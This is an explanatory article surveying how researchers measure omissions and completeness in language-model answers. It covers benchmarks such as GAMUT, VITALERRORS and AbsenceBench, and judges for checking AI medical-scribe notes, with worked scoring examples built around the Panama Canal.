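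In the entailment method, a language model splits the answer and the texts into short statements, discards those with little relevance and compares the rest in pairs. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "the canal opened in August 1914" entails "the canal opened in 1914". A statement from the texts counts as covered if a statement in the answer entails it. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of statements. Ten statements in the answer and 30 in the texts require 1,470 comparisons.

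In the question-answer method, the model writes questions that the texts and the answer address, such as "How did Colombia respond to the treaty?" It answers each question once from the answer under test and once from each text, then compares the replies. If the texts yield a reply that the answer doesn't, the answer is missing a fact. This method requires fewer comparisons because the model compares only replies to the same question.

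The direct method gives the model the question, the texts and the answer in a single prompt, and asks it to list what the answer covers and what it leaves out.

Testing these methods requires answers with known gaps. Dejl and colleagues found no suitable dataset, so they adapted two collections of conflicting texts. WikiContradict pairs Wikipedia passages that disagree, for example on whether Microsoft Office 2013 works on Windows Server 2022. People had already labelled 1,200 model answers as reflecting neither passage, one or both, so a correct completeness score would be 0 for neither, between 0 and 1 for one, and 1 for both. ConflictBank gives each question one synthetic text with the true answer and three with a false one. The researchers used 500 of its questions and checked whether scores rose and fell with the texts each answer matched.

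They ran each method with five open models, and the entailment method did worst with all of them. On WikiContradict, the direct method did better than the question-answer method with four models, and the two were too close to rank with the fifth. On ConflictBank, the question-answer method did better with three models and the direct method with one. The best direct version, which used Llama 4, gave scores consistent with the labels 85% of the time on average across both datasets, compared with 81% for the best question-answer version.

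These tests check only whether the score is plausible, which it could be even if the method named the wrong missing facts. The researchers therefore inspected the outputs of the best version of each method by hand on 50 WikiContradict examples, without knowing which method had produced each one. The direct method's lists were fully correct in 88% of cases, the question-answer method's in 66% and the entailment method's in 48%.

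The simplest method, a single prompt, seems to have done so well mainly because it kept the context. The entailment method often marked covered statements as missing and missing ones as covered, because it compared each pair of statements without the surrounding text. The question-answer method kept more context but lost relevant facts while writing and merging questions, steps that a single prompt doesn't have.

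The test material probably also helped the direct method. WikiContradict has only two passages per question, and Dejl and colleagues shortened the passages before scoring. On the longer texts in ConflictBank, the direct method with one of the models sometimes failed to match statements with the same meaning but different wording. Its results also varied more between judge models, with a standard deviation of 0.044, compared with 0.009 for the question-answer method.

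The choice of method changes the completeness score. On 500 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, the open model gpt-oss-120b scored highest of five models under both methods, but it scored 0.71 under the question-answer method and 0.83 under the direct method. That difference of 0.12 is larger than the gap between the best and worst models under either method. The question-answer method probably gave a lower score because it broke the texts into more facts.

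Using a fixed set of texts to define a complete answer also means requiring any false claims they contain. In ConflictBank, an answer that gives only the true fact counts as incomplete because it omits the false alternative. That is fine for testing whether a method detects omissions, but it would be a bad way to grade answers. If one text about the canal contained the false claim that Colombia had ratified the treaty, an accurate answer would lose credit for omitting it. The researchers therefore advise users to choose reliable sources.

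### Matching long lists

Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025), in *LongRecall*, came to the opposite conclusion about single prompts. Their method is given a list of expected facts and tries to match each one to a fact in the answer. It looks for facts with similar wording and asks a language model whether any of them entails the expected fact. If none does, it searches for facts with similar meaning.

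With Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge, they compared this procedure with a single prompt that contained every expected fact and every fact in the answer. They scored both approaches by F1, which here combines the share of reported matches that were correct and the share of true matches found. On 900 test cases, the staged procedure scored 0.86 against 0.52 on QAMPARI and 0.80 against 0.36 on RoMQA, two sets of questions whose answers are lists. On paragraphs written for experts' questions, the lead was smaller, at 0.53 against 0.42.

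The most striking error with the single prompt was that the judge matched an expected fact with itself. It marked the answer as containing Colombia's rejection of the treaty because that fact was in the reference list. Ardestani and colleagues attribute the error to the length of the prompt.

The labels for this comparison came from another language model, though they closely matched the researchers' own judgments on 160 pairs. The two papers also used different judge models, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was older and smaller than Llama 4. Their results therefore don't show whether list length or the judge's ability matters more. Checking a sample of matches by hand would be sensible before trusting a single prompt on a long list.

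### Expected facts from other answers

A benchmark can also build its list from existing answers to the same question. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFACT*, built the lists for FactRBench, a benchmark of 1,096 prompts, this way. For 649 prompts from real conversations with chatbots, they collected answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B, checked the claims against Google results and kept every claim the results supported. For the other 447, all questions from moderated Reddit forums, they extracted facts from highly voted human answers.

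The resulting lists are long, with reported averages of 71 and 64 facts. Because each list combines four models' true claims, it contains many facts that no single answer needs. If one model had mentioned the maximum length of ships in its canal answer, that fact would be on the list, and any answer that sensibly left it out would lose recall. The list also can't include a fact that all four models missed. Llama 3.1 405B was also among the models tested, so part of the list used to score it came from its own answers.

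Liu, Zhang and colleagues put most of their effort on VERIFACT into extracting facts, which it refines before verifying them. They had four annotators check 451 facts that SAFE's extractor had taken from model answers. About 13% were incomplete, and half of those had lost a condition. For example, one answer said the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for jewellery disappeared, but the extractor left out the part about demand. The extractor also missed about one causal or temporal link per answer.

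VERIFACT has three language models look for such faults and then rewrites the facts. It produced 19% fewer incomplete facts than the best alternative. This matters for questions like the canal question because a list of bare events could omit the connection between Colombia's decision and US support for Panama's independence, and an answer could then get full recall without explaining it.

FactRBench leaves out questions with many acceptable answers, such as a request for the ten best restaurants in Tokyo. No fixed list of required facts suits such a question.

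### Sub-questions and what gets lost in writing

Ju and colleagues designed the CRUX framework mainly to evaluate retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for passages and a language model writes an answer from them. The answer can omit a fact because the search missed it or because the model didn't use it. CRUX can distinguish these causes because it scores how well the passages and the final answer each cover the same set of sub-questions.

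A set of passages covers a sub-question if the judge rates at least one of them 3 or higher for it on the scale from 0 to 5. A second measure, density, accounts for length:

density = √[(coverage ÷ length) ÷ (coverage of the ideal passages ÷ their length)]

A text with the same coverage as the ideal passages but four times their length has a density of √(1/4), or 0.5. The square root reduces the penalty for length because each additional fact tends to take more words to include.

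To find the ideal passages, Ju and colleagues started with the source articles for a human-written summary. They dropped any sub-question that no source passage could answer, then added passages until the selection answered all the remaining sub-questions. The selection's coverage is therefore 100% by construction.

When the 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote answers from these passages, coverage fell from 100% to 64.6% on the 50 topics from DUC, a collection of news articles with human summaries, and to 61.8% on 100 topics from another news collection. The search could not have caused this loss, because the model was given every necessary passage. The task was also possible in the space available, since the human summaries of the DUC topics covered nearly everything, with a higher density than the ideal passages.

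With a real search, coverage is lost in both retrieval and writing. The system that produced the most complete DUC answers retrieved passages with 53.8% coverage and wrote answers with 44.6% coverage. Improving the search would therefore have helped more than improving the writing, though even a perfect search would have left a third of the sub-questions unanswered.

Errors by the judge may explain part of the apparent loss. When people rated 226 pairs of passages and sub-questions, the judge identified only 40% of the pairs they considered answerable. It scored the human summaries highly, but Ju and colleagues had generated the sub-questions from those summaries, so the wording probably matched better. On 30 complete answers, however, the judge's coverage scores had correlations of at least 0.8 with the human scores.

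With a threshold of 3, an inaccurate text can pass, because the judge's instructions allow that rating for a text with "noticeable gaps or inaccuracies". Ju and colleagues preferred a threshold of 3 over 5 partly because the coverage of retrieved passages then predicted the coverage of the final answers better, with a rank correlation of 0.68 instead of 0.56. A stricter threshold might be better for checking whether a reader would learn the right answer.

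### GAMUT's structured checklists

All of these lists treat expected facts as separate items that an answer either covers or doesn't. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this misrepresents many questions. Someone who asks which traditional dishes use an ingredient wants several good examples, and two answers with different examples can be equally good. An account of how something developed can state all the milestones correctly but in the wrong order.

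GAMUT, an August 2026 benchmark from Meta, has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. For example, a user might ask what a dish is and how to prepare it. The questions cover ten areas, including plants, food, vehicles and local places. They are short, with a median of 23 words, but a good answer needs several paragraphs and some research.

Each question has a structured description of a complete answer. Fixed rules turn the description into a checklist of narrow requirements, because judge models are more consistent on simple checks than on complicated instructions. The description uses five types of item:

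| Item type | Example | Checks it becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple knowledge | A date or the name of the object | One check |
| Strict list | The core ingredients of a dish | One check for each item |
| Flexible list | Dishes that use an ingredient | One or two checks of the form "name at least N of these", plus extra credit for naming more |
| Process | How an object reached its modern form | One check for each step, plus one or two for the order |
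| Relationship | How one option compares with another | One check for the related thing and one for each aspect of the connection |

A separate check covers any overall point of a list or process that no single item expresses, such as the fact that nearly every version of a dish uses red meat.

Every item belongs to one of three tiers. A correct answer must contain the Answer-Critical items, Valuable items improve it noticeably, and Context items give useful background. Optional material drops one tier when the rules create the checks. For example, a critical flexible list of seven dishes produces one critical check, "name at least two", and a Valuable check for each dish. An answer that names two dishes meets the requirement, and one that names five gets more credit. For lists of more than seven items, GAMUT sets a few higher thresholds instead of adding a check for every item.

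An answer to the canal question would need to describe a process. The required steps could be the French failure, Colombia's rejection, Panama's independence and the canal's opening, and a further check could test whether they appear in the right order. Missing steps don't affect this check, which fails only if the answer puts some of the steps it includes in the wrong order, so a very short answer passes easily.

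Gemini 3.1 Pro searched the web and drafted the questions and checklists, which people then revised over several rounds. A general pool of annotators couldn't improve on the drafted checklists, so a small team at Meta revised them. The finished checklists contain 15.2 checks on average, of which 5.9 are Answer-Critical. Of these checklists, 98% have at least one item more complex than a simple fact, and 86% include a flexible list.

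### What a contradiction costs

A judge model gives each check one of four verdicts: met, partly met, missing or contradicted. The score for a tier is:

tier score = (met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) ÷ (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

A contradiction subtracts two points from the numerator and counts as two checks in the denominator, so scores range from −1 to 1. The overall score weights the Answer-Critical tier at 0.6, the Valuable tier at 0.3 and the Context tier at 0.1. An answer that covers all the critical material and nothing else therefore scores 0.6, which the researchers consider roughly a pass.

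The ten expected facts for the canal question can serve as ten checks in one tier. Answer A, the short and accurate one, meets four and misses six, so it scores 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40. Answer B meets eight and contradicts two, including Colombia's rejection of the treaty, so it scores (8 − 4) ÷ (8 + 4) = 0.33. Under F1, B led A by 0.77 to 0.57 even when coverage replaced recall at 10. Answer C, the padded one, scores 0.20 and remains last.

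A still scores higher than B when the facts are divided into tiers. Suppose the French failure, Colombia's rejection, Panama's independence, the treaty with Panama and the opening are Answer-Critical, Goethals's work is Context and the other four facts are Valuable. A then scores 0.44 and B 0.36.

The weight of −2 affects which answer wins. With a weight of −1, B would score 0.60 and comfortably beat A, and the two would tie at about −1.7. The mathematics doesn't determine which weight to use. A weight of −2 suits someone who would rather miss a fact about Colombia than believe a false one, but a reader who plans to check everything might prefer B.

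The formula also separates B from the variant that omits the two facts and gets three French dates wrong. The variant scores 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80 and B scores 0.33, although their precision, coverage and F1 were identical.

Guessing also becomes less attractive. If A added a claim about one of its missing facts, its score would rise to 0.50 if the claim was right and fall to 0.18 if it contradicted the fact. The claim therefore needs about a 69% chance of being right to raise the expected score, compared with a one-in-three chance under F1@10.

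This protection covers only what is on the checklist. B loses no points for giving the wrong starting year for the French work, because no check mentions the year, and the variant gets its 0.80 despite three false dates. True but irrelevant claims are not penalized either. A model could therefore raise its score by writing at length about everything that might be on the list, as long as it didn't contradict the checks. GAMUT needs to be paired with precision and relevance scores.

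### How models did on GAMUT

The researchers tested 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also the main judge, scored highest at 58.7%. The table gives half of the results, including those for a text-only version in which the question names the subject, so the model doesn't have to recognise it.

| Model | GAMUT score (%) | Checks missing (%) | Checks contradicted (%) | Text-only score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
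| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 29.2 | 4.1 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 38.6 | 2.6 | 59.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 4.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 54.3 | 3.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 33.0 | 39.8 | 8.7 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 13.7 | 50.7 | 11.5 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1 | 68.3 | 8.3 | 17.7 |

Every model omitted far more checklist facts than it contradicted, and Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues conclude that omission is the dominant failure. That is clearly right for the facts on the checklists, but the figures don't count false claims about anything else, so they don't measure how often the models said something untrue.

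The contradictions still affect the ranking, and real answers show the same trade-off as A and B. Qwen3-VL 235B met more of the checks than GPT-4o and left fewer unaddressed (40% versus 54%). But GPT-4o finished slightly ahead because it contradicted fewer than half as many checks as Qwen did.

Much of the difficulty was in recognising the object in the photograph. Most models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the text-only version, a gap the researchers describe as roughly constant, but GPT-4o gained 22 points and Claude Opus 4.8 only seven. Opus 4.8 ranked third with photographs and fifth without them. The text-only scores are the better guide to completeness, and the best of them was about 26 points short of full marks.

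As judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the models identically, and their scores for each model differed by at most 1.8 points. Neither noticeably favoured its own answers. Qwen3-VL 235B gave scores 4 to 11 points higher but ranked the models in nearly the same order. The researchers did not compare these judges with human graders, so the agreement is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy.

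The checklists may also favor Gemini models. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted them, and the facts it listed may resemble those it includes in its own answers. Changing the judge can't reveal this, because every judge uses the same checklists. The effect may be small, since people revised the drafts and Gemini models also do well elsewhere. A direct test would be to have a different model draft the checklists for a few hundred of the questions.

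## Experiments that remove or falsify a known fact

A low recall score can mean that an answer left out something important or that the list of expected facts was poor. Researchers can remove this doubt by taking a good answer, deleting or falsifying one fact, and checking whether a score falls or a judge model flags the problem. Because they know what they changed, they can also compare how well a method detects omissions with how well it detects errors.

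### One key fact, missing or wrong

In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) built the VITALERRORS dataset from 6,733 queries. Of these, 3,000 are questions with a single answer, such as which tribe Geronimo belonged to, and the rest are open-ended, such as requests for a biography. GPT-4o answered each query in a paragraph, then made two altered copies of that paragraph, one without the most important piece of information and one with that information falsified. For Geronimo, the "missing" copy dropped the opening sentence, which called him an Apache leader, and the "wrong" copy changed "Apache" to "Sioux".

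FACTSCORE changed little. On single-answer queries, it averaged 82.6% for the normal answers, 82.8% for answers missing the key fact and 76.6% for answers with the key fact falsified. It measures precision, which doesn't count omissions and weights every claim equally. The answers contained 22 claims on average, so the six-point drop for falsified answers amounts to between one and two claims.

The VITAL metrics, which the same paper introduces, count only what matters most. GPT-4o labels each claim as vital, okay or less important to the query, under instructions to ignore whether the claim is true. "Geronimo was Sioux" therefore counts as vital. AutoNuggetizer supplies the expected facts, also labelled by importance, from documents that came with the query. Two of the metrics are proportions:

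vital precision = supported vital claims ÷ all vital claims in the answer

vital recall = vital expected facts covered ÷ all vital expected facts

The other two are yes-or-no flags on the whole answer. One flags an answer if any vital claim lacks support, and the other if the answer fails to cover any vital expected fact. All figures below are percentages.

| | Single-answer: normal | missing | wrong | Open-ended: normal | missing | wrong |
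|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTSCORE | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 78.8 |
| Vital precision | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 | 82.7 | 82.9 | 75.4 |
| Vital recall | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 | 40.9 | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| Flagged for an unsupported vital claim | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 | 52.7 | 45.5 | 73.8 |
| Flagged for an uncovered vital fact | 54.3 | 68.1 | 68.5 | 87.2 | 91.2 | 88.6 |

On single-answer queries, the flag for unsupported vital claims was raised on 90% of the answers with a falsified key fact and 45% of the normal ones, a difference of 45 points. The flag for uncovered facts was raised on 68% of the answers with the key fact deleted and 54% of the normal ones, a difference of only 14 points.

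On open-ended queries, a deletion raised the flag rate by just four points, because 87% of normal answers were already flagged. These queries had almost ten vital expected facts each, and hardly any single paragraph covers them all. Vital recall, which fell by nearly half on single-answer queries, shows deletions more clearly than the flag does.

The flag for uncovered facts caught 68% of deletions and 68% of falsehoods, so it doesn't distinguish between them. An answer that calls Geronimo Sioux, for example, also fails to say that he was Apache. The other flag does distinguish between them, at least on average, so an evaluator needs to report both flags.

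Some answers labelled as missing the key fact may still state it. The prompt given to GPT-4o included a worked example about whether air or water vapour is denser. The example's "missing" version omits the opening sentence but still ends by saying that water vapour is less dense than air. If GPT-4o copied this pattern, it is correct for a metric to pass the resulting answers. The "Sioux" copy has a similar problem because it later places Geronimo in a band of the Chiricahua Apache.

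GPT-4o also cut more than one fact. Single-answer responses lost about a quarter of their claims and open-ended ones almost a third.

### Finding a deleted line

For *AbsenceBench*, a much simpler test, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and GitHub code changes, so they knew exactly what was missing. They gave models both the original and the shortened text and asked for the missing lines. If the original sequence is 117, 121, 125, 129 and the shortened one is 117, 125, 129, the right answer is 121.

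The researchers scored 14 models by F1, computed over the lines each model reported as missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average at 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 69.6%, both with extra reasoning switched on. GPT-4o scored 42.0%. Scores varied widely by type of material, with Gemini scoring 95.4% on number sequences and 30.9% on code changes. No model scored above 40% on code.

The researchers also ran the reverse test on three of the models, inserting lines from Harry Potter at the same rate and asking the models to find them. All three scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code. Their scores for deletions were about 57 points lower on average. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a line about Hogwarts is conspicuous in the middle of a code change. A false claim about Colombia in an account of the Panama Canal would be much less noticeable.

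Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which current language models relate one part of a text to another. At each position, the model computes how much weight to give to other positions. It can give weight to the positions an inserted line occupies, but a deleted line has no positions in the text.

To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average scores rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (without extra reasoning), from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. A row of underscores also helped, but less. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because a marker also shows the model where to look, which would help any reader comparing two long texts.

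All these models date from 2025 or earlier. A short program can also solve the task exactly, so a current model that can run code should have little trouble with it. Grading is harder because the judge has no original copy of the answer to compare against and must notice a missing fact rather than a missing line.

### Making sure that a fact is absent

Several companies sell "AI scribes", systems that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. In three published audits, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of errors in such notes. Vendors often use a judge model to check each note against the transcript. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judges notice omissions.

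Each of the 500 pairs consists of a clean note and a copy with one planted fault. In 298 pairs the copy lacks a fact, and in the other 202 it has an added or altered one. The researchers did not use clinicians' notes from two public collections of mock consultations as the clean notes, because they audited 98 of them against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

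To build their own answer key, the researchers had a model list the facts in each consultation transcript without seeing any note. Three further model calls checked that the transcript supported each fact, that the fact mattered clinically and that nothing came from outside the transcript. On consultations whose human writers had listed the facts in advance, this procedure recovered 646 of 650 facts. The researchers then used the list to repair the clinician's note until it was complete or nearly complete.

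Deleting a fact from the repaired note was difficult. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, so the researchers mapped every mention before cutting. A panel of models from different developers then checked whether the fact was gone and the note still read naturally. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed, and the researchers discarded the rest. VITALERRORS had no comparable check, so its surviving facts are a greater concern.

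The researchers also deliberately left traces of some removed facts. Of the 293 omissions in their main evaluation set, 150 leave no trace of the fact, 86 leave a fragment, and 57 leave the fact stated elsewhere in the note.

### What eight judges noticed

The eight judge designs cover every combination of three choices: whether the judge checks accuracy alone or both accuracy and completeness, whether it gives a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it runs once or eight times with the results combined. All eight used the same GPT-family model with no extra reasoning.

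Fox and colleagues measured paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge scores the faulty note below its clean version, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. They also recorded how often each judge flagged a note considered alone, since a real user never has the clean version.

| Judge checks | Reply | Runs | Paired: added or altered facts | Paired: omissions | Flags notes with an omission | Flags clean notes |
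|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy | yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Accuracy and completeness | yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness | yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Accuracy | score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy | score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
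| Accuracy and completeness | score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy and completeness | score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Four of these judges had no instruction to look for omissions, so they unsurprisingly failed to find any. The other four had that instruction but reached only 0.539 to 0.634. Asking the yes/no judges about completeness mostly made them flag more notes in general. They flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but also nearly a third of the clean ones.

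Rewording the judge's prompt helped a little. The prompt for the researchers' own commercial judge included the rule that omissions are not errors, and deleting that rule did not help. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 16% to 26%, with false alarms unchanged at 12%. An automatic prompt optimiser produced no improvement that carried over to new notes.

Results depend partly on the judge model. With a Gemini model, the single-run scoring judge that checks completeness flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and no more than 4% of clean ones. None of the GPT-based designs managed this. The Gemini judge was still far better at spotting added and altered facts than omissions. DeLucia and colleagues also found that completeness judges performed close to chance when compared with clinicians.

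People may not have this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025) in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught only between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, and about the same share of the planted errors.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

"Is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing specific to look for. "Does the note record the allergy to clindamycin?" does. Fox and colleagues' remedy replaces the first question with many of the second kind:

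1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 on average.
2. Another call removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A judge model compares the list with the note and gives each fact a verdict of fully present, partly present or absent. Facts marked absent get a second look.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

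This caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. Among notes missing a critical fact, it caught 39.7%. Each flag names the missing fact, so a doctor knows what to check.

Step 4's rule about critical facts catches more omissions than the usual approach, which averages the verdicts into a coverage score. One missing fact among 38 barely changes the average, which is 0.953 for clean notes and 0.929 for notes with an omission. FACTSCORE has the same problem with one false claim among 22. On a held-out part of the data, the rule caught 20.6% of the omissions and a cutoff on the average caught 7.6%, with the same verdicts and the same rate of false alarms.

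The researchers also gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for a single score. Paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634, compared with 0.786 for a simpler version of the pipeline that gives a separate verdict on each fact. So the list accounted for about a third of the gain, and the separate verdicts accounted for the rest. Letting the ordinary judge reason at length, without the list, raised discrimination to 0.670.

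A cheaper alternative is a prompt from the prompt optimiser that has the judge list the transcript's facts and check each one in a single call. Without room to reason, the judge couldn't do this and performed poorly. With extra reasoning, it caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%, and cost about $0.05 a note compared with $0.45 for the full pipeline. However, its flag is only a score below 10, which doesn't show what is missing.

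Dejl and colleagues found that asking a model directly about missing content worked better than splitting texts into statements. This seems to be the opposite result, but their texts were short, and their prompt asked the model to list what the answer covered and omitted, which is closer to the single-call version of the remedy than to a judge that returns one score.

The pipeline scores coverage, which a made-up fact doesn't lower, so its paired discrimination on added and altered facts was only 0.661, worse than any of the eight ordinary judges. Anyone using the pipeline needs a second judge for accuracy. The single-call version didn't have this problem and scored 0.978.

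The pipeline's good result may also be partly circular, because it lists facts from the transcript in much the same way that the researchers built their answer key. A cruder fact-by-fact method with different prompts reached a similar 0.801, which suggests that this resemblance isn't the whole explanation. A doctor also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which judgment came from which, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten.

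That doctor was Sebastian Fox, the lead author, who works for Composo. According to the paper's statement of competing interests, the authors build evaluation tools commercially, so the company stands to gain if ordinary judges look inadequate and a more elaborate product looks necessary. But the researchers released the benchmark, the prompts and the judgements made on it, and they reported poor results for their own commercial judge. They also found that a single cheap call caught more omissions than their pipeline. It would be worth having an independent group check the main result, which they could do fairly easily.

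### When the fact survives somewhere else

The method failed on the 57 notes that had lost a fact's main statement but repeated the fact elsewhere. The rule about critical facts flagged none of them. The single-call version flagged four (7%), about the same as its false-alarm rate.

Whether this counts as failure depends on what the text is for. In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full dataset, the surviving mention sat under a different heading. A doctor who looks for an examination finding in the examination section won't see it, even if the assessment mentions it. But someone who reads an account of the Panama Canal from start to finish will see Colombia's rejection of the treaty even if only the last paragraph mentions it, so a completeness score should give the answer credit for that expected fact.

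The results for notes with no surviving trace of the fact are therefore more relevant to long-form answers, and they look better. On these notes, the best ordinary judge had a paired discrimination of 0.690, up from 0.634 overall. The single-call method still caught only 53% of them, even though the researchers had made sure that the fact was gone.

### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

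Many evaluation methods break an answer into claims and check each one. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested whether this helps a judge label an answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported by a reference answer. Under one prompt, the judge had to split the answer into claims. Under another, it had to split the reference and check whether the answer covered each part. Under a third, it had to apply a rubric of qualities such as correctness and completeness without splitting anything.

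The partial answers came from ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that each have several correct answers. Each partial answer included only the first half of the correct answers to its question. The false answers came from TruthfulQA, a collection of common misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of each type that the judges labelled correctly.

| Judge model | Partial answers: split the answer | rubric | split the reference | False answers: split the answer | rubric | split the reference |
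|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.5 | 70.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 94.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.0 | 46.5 | 87.0 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 95.5 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5 | 45.5 | 74.5 | 93.0 | 87.0 | 91.5 |

Splitting the answer worked badly on partial answers because it produces a list of what the answer says, and every item on that list is true. For example, one answer gave July 28, 1923 as the date construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge began, while the reference added that work on the arch began in October 1928. Claude Opus 4.6 rated the answer fully supported when it split the answer and partially supported with either of the other prompts. In a smaller test, adding the word "completeness" to the splitting prompt didn't close the gap.

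On false answers, splitting the answer did at least as well as the rubric with every judge, but the differences were small and statistically significant only for Gemini Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zhang tested Sonnet on these two prompts alone. On partial answers, splitting both texts in one call was less accurate than splitting only the reference, with all three judges tested, and it cost more.

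These results agree with Fox and colleagues' remedy, since their pipeline also starts from the source. But the advantage depends on what counts as complete. Zhang labelled 60 of the answers by hand and accepted nine of the supposedly partial ones as fully supported. One of the nine gave the date the question asked for, when the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, but left out when Congress passed it. Under these looser labels, splitting the answer beat the rubric by one or two answers out of 60, and splitting the reference came last.

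One person's labels on 60 answers aren't enough to decide which standard is better, but they do show that a strict method can penalise an answer for leaving out things nobody asked about. In another test, splitting the reference led to most of 100 ordinary model-written answers being marked incomplete. Nobody had checked whether those answers were incomplete, though some probably were.

A judge has to be given the source, whichever text it splits. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), by Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak of the company Hosho, gives an example in which a user asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The system replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't allow an estimate. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it identified one with a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

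Kumar and colleagues also found that a judge needs only about a tenth of the source, the part closest to the claims it is checking. That part probably isn't enough for detecting omissions, because a search that starts from the answer's claims will tend to miss the passages that the answer left out.

### Unknown, or merely left out?

An answer can omit Colombia's rejection of the treaty because the model doesn't know about it or because the model knows but leaves it out. The first case calls for better sources, and the second for better instructions or training. Planted omissions don't help distinguish these causes, since in VITALERRORS GPT-4o had stated the key information itself before deleting it.

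One way to find out is to ask for the same fact directly. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested 16 models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on 3,000 facts about 600 topics from Wikipedia. They asked about each fact separately and also asked one long question per topic that covered five facts. Nearly every model was either right in both formats or wrong in both for 73% to 78% of the facts. When the results differed, the model was usually right in the short answer and wrong in the long one.

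Accuracy fell over the course of the long question, from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. After four correct facts in a row, the next was correct 57% of the time, compared with 24% after three wrong ones. Part of this pattern may reflect that models know some topics better than others.

Most long-form failures by these small models look like missing knowledge, according to a rough estimate from the published figures. For every model, more facts were wrong in both the short and long answers than were right in both. If the two formats agree on at least 73% of facts, at least 37% must have been wrong in both, and at most 27% were right only in the short answer. Of the facts that a model failed to give correctly in the long answer, it could therefore state at most 27 ÷ (27 + 37), or about 42%, when asked directly.

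Larger models know more, so a greater share of their failures may be facts they know and leave out. The study can't confirm this. Its judge gave a fact 0 whether the long answer got it wrong or never mentioned it, so the number of omissions is unknown. The study also provides limited evidence about omissions in general because its long questions named all five facts. Those questions tested whether models could deliver explicitly requested information, whereas a question like "How did the Panama Canal come to be built?" leaves the model to decide what belongs in the answer.

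A better test would use open questions, separate omissions from errors, and then ask the model about each omitted fact. These follow-up questions would need to avoid giving away the answer, for example by asking "How did Colombia respond to the treaty?" instead of "Did Colombia reject the treaty?"

### Planted faults and natural ones

Planting a fault lets experimenters know what is wrong with a note, but it also makes the note tidier than most real ones. Fox and colleagues' faulty notes each have a single fault and are otherwise as complete as they could make them, whereas real notes tend to have several gaps. The rest of a note with a planted fault also still reads as though its author knew the missing fact, but a real note may not read that way if its author never noticed the fact.

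Fox and colleagues measured some of the difference by running their methods on 261 notes from three commercial scribes. A panel had verified an omission in 87 of these and found no fault in the other 174. Detection went up, and false alarms went up much more:

| Method | Planted: omissions flagged | Planted: clean notes flagged | Real: omissions flagged | Real: cleared notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
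| Full pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single call with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

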